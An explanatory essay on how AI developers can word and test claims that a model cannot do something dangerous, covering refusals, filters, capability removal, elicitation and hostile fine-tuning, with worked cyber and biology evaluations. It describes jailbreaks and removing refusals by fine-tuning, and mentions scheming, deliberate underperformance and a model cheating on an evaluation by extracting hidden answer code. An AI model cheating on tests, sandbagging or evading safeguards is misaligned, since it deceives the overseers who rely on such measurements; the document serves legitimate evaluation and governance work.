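# When a developer can credibly claim that an AI model cannot do something

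## Four ways to limit what an AI model does

Companies that build AI models often say that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a weapon or break into a company's network. That claim can rest on four different measures. The company may forbid the use in its terms (a usage policy). It may have trained the model to decline such requests (a trained refusal). It may run software around the model that blocks them (a wrapper). Or the model may lack the ability because the company kept the subject out of the training or tried to erase it afterwards (capability removal). Several of these measures can produce much the same unhelpful reply, but they differ in where the dangerous knowledge is and what someone would need to do to reach it.

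### From training to service

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. A large model has billions of weights, which are set during training. The developer runs many examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. What the model learns about a subject, such as locks or viruses, is mixed into the same weights that hold its grammar and arithmetic rather than entered at a known location, which is one reason why removing a subject is hard.

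The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or refuse them. Fine-tuning makes these behaviours more reliable by training the model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations that show how the developer wants it to handle requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that pre-training set, at a small fraction of the cost, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can alter its behaviour without paying for its pre-training.

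The finished weights are a file, which does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and runs it. Most users never handle the file and instead use the model through a service, which consists of the model and everything the developer runs around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a service that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Some developers keep the file private, while others publish it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. A statement can be true of a service but false of the model inside it, and much of the trouble with claims that an AI "cannot" do something comes from confusing the two.

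### Permission, disposition and ability

Saying that a model "cannot" do something may mean that the user isn't allowed to use it for that purpose, that the model won't do it when asked, or that the model is unable to do it. Contracts and laws determine what the user is allowed to do. Fine-tuning shapes the model's disposition, which is what it will do when asked. The model's capability is what it can do when someone seriously tries to get it to, regardless of what it does by default.

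Researchers who test models also distinguish ability from disposition. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, separates capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that the two were largely independent, as more capable models were not inherently safer under pressure. Evidence about one is therefore poor evidence about the other. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds a distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). A model that correctly explains how to open a lock has the competence, but failing to give a useful answer doesn't show that a model lacks it, because its developer may have trained it to hold back or the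 tester may have asked badly.

Anthropic's announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows how easily the questions can be confused. It describes Claude Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and says Claude Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". It also says that the two products share one underlying model and that Fable 5's safeguards account for the difference. The quoted claim may well be right about what users can get out of the Fable 5 service, but as a claim about the weights it would contradict the rest of the post.

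### One request under four limits

Suppose a user asks an AI model how to pick a particular make of padlock, and the developer would prefer that the model not explain. Lock-picking is a harmless example, but the mechanics are the same for more serious requests.

If a usage policy is the only limit, a user who asks for prohibited instructions still gets them. The developer may notice the conversation and close the account, or a court may get involved, but by then the user has the answer, and the knowledge remains in the model's weights. Developers still need usage policies because the wording of a request often does not reveal how the answer will be used. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a 2024 post on how the company wanted its models to behave, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. OpenAI wants the model to answer, even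 though a thief could use the same list. It treats such use as "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", to be handled through its usage policies and possible action against the account.

A trained refusal stops the exchange earlier. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which requests of this sort are politely declined, and the model then declines the padlock question too. It generates the refusal word by word, like any other output, and the padlock instructions remain in its weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a Frontier Model Forum report on practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body, states that current safety training changes "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". Only a learned tendency to refuse blocks the answer, and it works only when the model recognises the request as one it should decline.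 A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model or service to do what its limits should prevent, exploits the cases where the model fails to recognise this. The model can also refuse harmless requests, such as an honest question from an apprentice locksmith.

With a wrapper, software outside the model does the blocking, so the model itself may have no tendency to refuse. This software usually includes a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks whether a request or an answer should go through. One classifier may block the padlock question before it reaches the model. Another may check the answer as the model produces it and cut it off halfway, so that part of the instructions exists on the developer's computers but never reaches the user. Wrappers can also withhold tools, such as web search. The Frontier Model Forum puts identity checks and tiers of access in a separate family from the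 detection of harmful content, but they belong together for judging a claim because both operate outside the weights and depend on the developer controlling access to the model.

Users can rarely tell a wrapper from a trained refusal. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and acknowledges that users experience this as the model refusing. Someone who tests a claim by chatting with the service will see that it didn't answer, but may not learn what blocked the answer.

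Capability removal differs from these methods because the padlock question reaches the model and nothing blocks the reply. If the developer removed lock-picking from the training text, the model will answer vaguely or wrongly, perhaps with great confidence. The knowledge is still available in locksmiths' manuals and on the web. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models lacked the filtered knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A model that never learned about padlocks might likewise explain a page of a locksmith's manual that the user pastes in.

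Even if developers filter a topic out of the training data, the model may still work it out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may assemble a dangerous ability from harmless pieces of knowledge. A model that learned about springs, pins and tolerances from engineering texts, for example, knows most of what it needs to understand a padlock. Removing those texts too would make the model worse at ordinary mechanical questions.

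A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training. This method, called unlearning, changes the model's weights so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge, which saves the cost of retraining from scratch. However, it also makes it harder to tell whether the knowledge is still in the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cautions that unlearning can obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The model would fail to answer the padlock question in either case, so that question can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

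### What the opponent has to work with

People have attacked each of these limits with varying success, which depends a good deal on what the attacker has access to. Bengio and colleagues place the ways of sharing a model on a scale from models no outsider can use to models published with their data and code. Four levels on that scale matter most for a claim that a model cannot do something.

The lowest level of access is chat, where the user types into the developer's own application and is subject to the full wrapper of safeguards around the model. A programming interface (API) lets the user send requests from their own software, which makes it practical to try thousands of variations and to build the model into other products. Safeguards that belong to the chat application may not apply to API requests, but those on the developer's servers still can.

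Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a version of the model on them and runs it for the customer. The customer can thus change the weights without receiving them, which means a trained refusal can be removed even from a closed model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that closed models share this problem with open ones, though removing refusals is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The developer of a closed model keeps some control. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer could screen customers, run classifiers over their examples, and compare the model's safety before and after fine-tuning.

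At the top of the scale, the opponent has the weights and can run the model on their own machines and train it further with nobody watching. Opponents usually get the weights because the developer published them, but theft would have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so a developer that has never published its weights still has some reason to consider whether its claim would hold if they were stolen. However, Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

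Auditors use other terms for access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and studying outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car and white-box access to inspecting every component, but places access to fine-tuning between the two. Because the terms are not always used in the same way, a claim is clearer if it states the access directly. The level of access matters for honest testers too. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators who can use only the commercial product may underestimate what a model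 can do, because the product's guardrails hide its full capabilities.

| What the opponent has | Usage policy | Trained refusal | Wrapper | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | In force; the developer can close the account | In place | In place | Still missing, though the user can paste knowledge in |
| Programming interface | In force; the developer can close the account | In place | Mostly in place; parts tied to the chat application may be absent | Still missing, though the user can paste knowledge in |
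| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | In force; the developer can close the account | The user may train it away | In place; the developer can also screen the training examples | The user may teach it, if the examples pass screening |
| The weights | Licence terms and the law only; no account to close | Comes with the file, but the holder can train it away | Gone | Still missing until the holder teaches it or supplies it in the prompt |

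The wrapper column changes most abruptly when a developer releases the weights. Filters, identity checks and monitoring work only when the developer controls access to the model, and anyone who has the weights can run it without them. Some developers publish a guard model alongside the weights to screen requests and answers. Tse and colleagues consider this useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but trivial to disable. A usage policy can still be written into the licence, but it restrains only people who choose to comply. Hosting platforms also carry modified versions of open-weight models whose uploaders did not reliably keep the original restrictions.

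A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it remains when someone else runs the model. Its value then depends on how much further training it survives, which researchers call tamper resistance. If the model lacks an ability altogether, an attacker has no hidden skill to recover. They have to find the relevant material and train the model on it, or include it in each request. How much work this takes depends on the subject and on whether the ability was really absent.

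Developers normally combine several of these limits, and can change them without changing the model. Z.AI, for example, widened access to its model GLM-5.3 in steps. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, that wider access and the programming interface came next, and that the full weights followed once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Once the weights were published, any claim about GLM-5.3 that relied on filters run by Z.AI would no longer have applied to all users.

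## Wording the claim so that it can be tested

No experiment could settle the claim "Our model cannot help write malware," because it doesn't specify what counts as help or who is asking for it. If a tester gets the model to write some malicious code, the developer can reasonably answer that the code didn't run, that the tester was a professional, or that customers use a different version. Even if a hundred testers fail, a critic can reasonably answer that the next one might have succeeded.

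The word "cannot" is part of what makes such a claim hard to test. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that having a capability means that the model would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". To apply this definition, a tester has to choose example tasks, a standard of success and the conditions under which the model works, and decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat filters and hidden instructions as conditions around the model, but they consider this largely a matter of convention, so a claim needs to state which convention it follows. They also point out that a model that could not create malware alone might still enable inexperienced programmers to create it.

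### Seven things to fill in

A claim becomes testable once it specifies seven things. Each row below shows two ways of filling in one of them.

| Part of the claim | Easier to defend: the model cannot do this | Harder to defend: the model cannot do this |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a complete new virus | Improve any part of an existing one |
| Threshold of success | Succeed in half of all attempts | Succeed once in a hundred attempts |
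| Weights or service | As a service, with filters running | As bare weights |
| Who is trying | For an office worker who has never programmed | For a professional security tester |
| Access | Through a chat window | After fine-tuning |
| Time and money | In an afternoon, for nothing | In a year, for $1 million |
| Date | With the methods known today | With any method that anyone finds later |

Even careful developers can leave parts of a claim undefined. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praised the argument as unusually explicit, but they found no definition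 of "severe harm" and had to supply their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The claim applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition under which it would stop holding sooner.

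The form of the task can change the conclusion too. OpenAI's report on o3 included a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was no better at this than the old one.

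### Safety cases and the inability template

Even a precise claim needs an argument that connects it to the evidence. Industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim after all.

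*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer might use into four groups. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system could not cause one given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will behave well even though it could cause serious harm. A developer making a deference argument relies on credible AI advisers that vouch for the system.

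The UK government's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, have worked out the inability argument in the most detail. Their template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), uses hacking as its example and assumes that no safeguards are in place. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is too vague to test, and each step of the template makes it more specific.

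The developer begins with risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a "technical non-expert" might look for weaknesses in the computer systems of a power or water company and exploit them. Goemans and colleagues define this attacker as someone like a data analyst, with some technical skill but little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The threshold is the skill level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience, and the AI system must not raise the non-expert to that level.

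Testing every combination of attacker, method and target would take too long, so the template starts with the harmful routes that demand the least skill. If the system can't help anyone with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This approach covers only known kinds of attack. The developer has to watch for new kinds after release and be ready to take the system offline, though that won't stop anyone who has a copy of the weights.

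The next step is to choose proxy tasks, because a developer can't test a model by having it attack a real water company. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, which are easy to score because the player either finds a string of text hidden in a target system or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well people at each skill level do on the same exercises without the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick tasks at which the model does badly, and that volunteers in an experiment may be less motivated than real attackers.

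The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. The model may attempt the tasks alone or with hints from a human overseer, or the developer may measure how much the model improves people's performance. One setting is rarely enough, because an attacker with some technical skill could achieve more by building the model into an automated agent than by chatting with it.

Finally, the system has to score below the pass mark in each setting, and the developer has to show that the evaluators tried hard enough to make it pass. Goemans and colleagues consider an evaluation inadequate if it gets less out of the system than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably could. Evaluators therefore need much less effort to support a claim about a data analyst with $1,000 than one about a government's hackers.

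The AI Security Institute doesn't expect its template to work for every model. Its summary, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, advises less confidence in the argument as scores approach the threshold. Suppose the pass mark is 40%, the share of exercises that apprentices solve. If the model solves 3%, the conclusion holds even if the exercises are somewhat unrealistic and the pass mark is somewhat wrong. If it solves 37%, a small error in either could reverse the conclusion, as could deliberate underperformance by the model.

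The strongest models reached this point quickly. Early in 2025 the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. A developer that cannot rule out a capability can still make claims about its safeguards, but it cannot claim inability.

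### What a failed attempt proves

A more basic objection applies even to weak models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better prompts, better tools or more training, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have found everything it can do. In one set of tests on a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* likewise treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

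Companies have often failed to explain how they get from results to conclusions. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of them. It concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why the model fell short of that threshold. DeepMind gave no human scores to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of these.

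Reed and colleagues also checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under the checklist, developers should report, among other things, which safeguards were active during testing and what results would falsify their conclusions. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions for falsification, although Reed and colleagues had chosen them because they were among the most detailed available. This omission doesn't show that the companies' conclusions were false. For example, AI Lab Watch describes cyber tests by Meta in which better methods raised the score from 5% to 100%. It thinks that Meta's reasoning was wrong, but that the model still had no dangerous capability.

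Companies could fix their reports fairly easily by stating what would change their minds. The lower-bound problem is harder, and it rules out any claim that a model could not do something under any circumstances. But a useful claim can be narrower. Nobody expects a security door to withstand every possible attack. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* describes an attack's success within a given time as depending on the attackers' tools, number and sophistication. Smartcard evaluators similarly use the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) to rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it requires. They score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, because an attack that took experts months to find may be easy to repeat once someone publishes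 a script, as may a jailbreak once it is published.

Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this for misuse by people. They write that evaluators then need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit, and that evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can. Evaluators have an advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training while attackers cannot, but they lose it if the weights become public. Evaluators may well elicit less than a state with secret expertise and a large budget. The argument also fails for an AI system that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had elicited. Bounded claims are therefore most convincing when they cover amateur attackers with little money over a short period.

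### One vague sentence, rewritten four times

Suppose a developer wants to replace the claim "our model cannot help write malware" with a testable one about its model, M2. Outside experts write 50 tasks in advance, each asking for a malicious program, and a program counts only if it works on an isolated test computer. The attacker is Goemans and colleagues' technical non-expert, with $1,000 and four weeks. The numbers in the claims are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own. It should also avoid relying on a word like "novice", because Goemans and colleagues give their novice up to $1,000, whereas *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) allows almost $30,000.

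If the limit is a usage policy, the developer could write:

> As of 1 December 2026, our terms prohibit all customers from using the M2 service to write malware, whether through chat or the API. We close an account within seven days of confirming a single violation.

This claim would be false if any customer's contract allowed them to write malware, or if a confirmed offender's account were still open on the eighth day. It would not be false if a user got working malware, even on the first attempt. The claim gives no figure for the attacker's time and money because it doesn't imply that the attacker will meet any obstacle. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests turning a rule about what users may not do into a requirement that safeguards prevent it, and naming the attackers and assumptions. That is good advice, but it produces a different claim, which needs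 evidence about refusals or filters.

For a trained refusal, the claim is about the weights as the developer trained them:

> As of 1 December 2026, a technical non-expert who can send any prompts to the unmodified M2 weights, with no filters running, will get working programs for at most two of the 50 tasks within four weeks and a budget of $1,000.

A tester who fits the description and gets three working programs refutes the claim, even with a jailbreak copied from the internet. If every tester fails, how much that proves depends on how many tried. The testers need access to the model without its wrapper, since a blocked request can look like a refusal. The developer should also report how many tasks M2 completes without refusal training. If it completes 45, readers will know that the model has the ability and that only refusals prevent its use. The claim covers only unmodified weights,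 so fine-tuning the refusals away would not refute it, and it offers little reassurance about an open-weight model.

For a wrapper, the claim covers the whole service and needs an end date:

> From 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027, a technical non-expert using the M2 service through chat or the programming interface, with its filters and account bans in force, will need more than four weeks or more than $1,000 to get working programs for three of the 50 tasks.

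A tester who gets three through the live service within three weeks and within the budget refutes the claim. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer might gather evidence for such a claim. Hired attackers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the number each attacker has got answered against the time spent. It then adds the time a real user would lose to account bans and estimates whether the total effort would deter people. Testing continues after release, because attackers share what they learn. In their example, the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead because it expects to need up to a month to repair a failing safeguard. The claim covers only people who use the service, so someone who steals the weights and runs them without filters does not refute it.

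If the developer claims that the ability is missing from the model, the attacker should get nearly everything:

> As of 1 December 2026, a technical non-expert with the M2 weights will complete no more of the 50 tasks in four weeks, on a budget of $1,000, than a similar person with only web search. The person with the weights may fine-tune them, connect them to tools and paste in any public document.

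The comparison is necessary because some people would complete a few tasks without any AI. If a group with M2 reliably does better than a group without it, the claim is false. This holds whether fine-tuning revived old knowledge or taught the model something new, because the attacker gets the same help either way. A developer that also wants to claim the knowledge was never in the weights has to state and test that separately. Few developers could truthfully make even the comparative claim about malware. Writing it takes ordinary programming skills, so a model good enough to sell as a coding assistant would almost certainly help the group that had access to it.

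## Measuring what the model can do with its limits off

Before choosing among these claims, M2's developer needs to know how many of the 50 malware tasks the model completes with its safeguards removed. If it completes none, even with skilled help, the developer doesn't need refusals or filters to stop people from writing malware with it. If it completes any, further claims are about who can get past the safeguards and how much effort or money that takes.

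A test with the limits on can't distinguish a model that is unable to answer from one that refuses to. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

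### Getting the most out of a model

Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out the most a model can do. It makes sense to start with methods that need few resources and move on to those that need more. How far to go depends on the attacker named in the claim.

The first step is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Outsiders usually depend on the developer to provide one. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. That text can help testers tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, misunderstood the task or decided not to help. The effect of removing refusals depends on the subject. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused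 in their hacking tests, so this step made no difference there.

Results also depend on the model's tools and prompts. A model with a terminal can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again, while one that can only write text has to get the program right without running it. A poor harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds back the results, can make a capable model look weak. So can a small budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The AI Security Institute ran several models through The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and let some of them use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps. If the testers had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored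 zero, the same as a model that got stuck at the first step.

Tools also give a model ways to cheat. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's measurement of the model's skill at software tasks depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. In a test of hacking, though, getting at hidden files is part of the skill, so the model's ability could be understated if those runs count as failures.

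Testers should also let the model try many times, because an attacker can. Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can recognise a success, such as a program that runs. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought that well-resourced attackers might manage this when searching published code for flaws, but that so many attempts would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. On biology questions, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve the score.

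Expert help is more expensive. A specialist can divide a problem into parts, point out a mistake or suggest where to look next. In Wallace and colleagues' simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. A model that succeeds only with hints may have most of the technical skills but lack the judgement to choose among them. An attacker with some experience could supply that judgement.

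The last step is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, or on harmless tasks that need the same skills. Developers of closed models may be able to skip this step if their claim covers only people who can't change the weights, but developers of open-weight models can't. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. They also point out that a skilled team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A claim about what a novice could do with an open-weight model therefore has to account for fine-tuning by skilled teams. This has already happened with other kinds of misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found versions of open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

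### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI carried out all these steps on gpt-oss-120b before the company published the model's weights. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do, using OpenAI's training system. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

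For biology, they removed the model's refusals, gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist data, some of which they developed with biosecurity experts. They noted that assembling such data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept a professional-level set for the final test. They also tested it on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

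The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks.

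Fine-tuning improved the model's biology scores considerably, partly because it stopped refusing. It still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. On four more tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

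Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints, although the researchers expected that a human professional could solve them all. Gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking itself. A later model that is better at long tasks might therefore pass the same tests without special training in hacking.

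OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. The tests are much better evidence than a refusal rate because the people who ran them had the weights, a large budget and a reason to succeed. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3, which AI Lab Watch had criticised as unexplained. If o3 was actually above the biological threshold, a model that did nearly as well may have been too.

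Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might have done better. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and did not give the model back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the three Chinese models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. They also warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases could each add a little and together make a dangerous ability freely available.

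It is unclear whether any other developer of a leading open-weight model has since published a comparable study. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues described research of this kind but didn't mention a later example from another developer. They mention safety evaluations of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 before its weights were released, but don't describe any hostile fine-tuning. Developers may have run such tests privately, but readers can't give them credit for unpublished results.

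### A network that one model failed to break into

The hacking results for gpt-oss went out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a test of three newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Zero Energy had stronger defences than The Last Ones, which was weakly defended, and it lacked the kind of route that the builders of The Last Ones had planted for models to find.

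In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute spent five months on the work.

| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
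| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated equipment fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test conditions affect how strongly these results support a claim in either direction. To measure ability, the institute rightly had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a user of the public service could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access. The institute also mistakenly gave them more initial access to internal systems than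 it had intended, but no login details, so in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold.

The missing defenders and the extra access made the task easier. That weakens the case that the Astra models could break into a real company from outside, but it strengthens the evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was less able, since it failed even with these advantages. The lack of internet access may have made the task harder, which would have the opposite effect on both conclusions. The institute also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

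A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra before release, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. These models have already shown that they can break into Zero Energy, so testers don't need better prompts or a larger budget to establish it.

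The question remains open for GPT-5.6 Sol, as it does for any model that has only failed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports a similar result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In one set of challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. On the hard ones, they scored 17% and 39%, respectively. Both scored zero on the "Elite" challenges, although GPT-6 Astra was clearly much closer to solving them.

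### What a run of failures proves

How much a score of zero proves depends on how many attempts lie behind it. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and that the attempts don't affect one another. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n failures can then ask how high p could be before such a long run of failures would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the answer comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p:

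p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were higher than this, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For large n, the formula is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials, all failures | The success rate is probably below | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% fails every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
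| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

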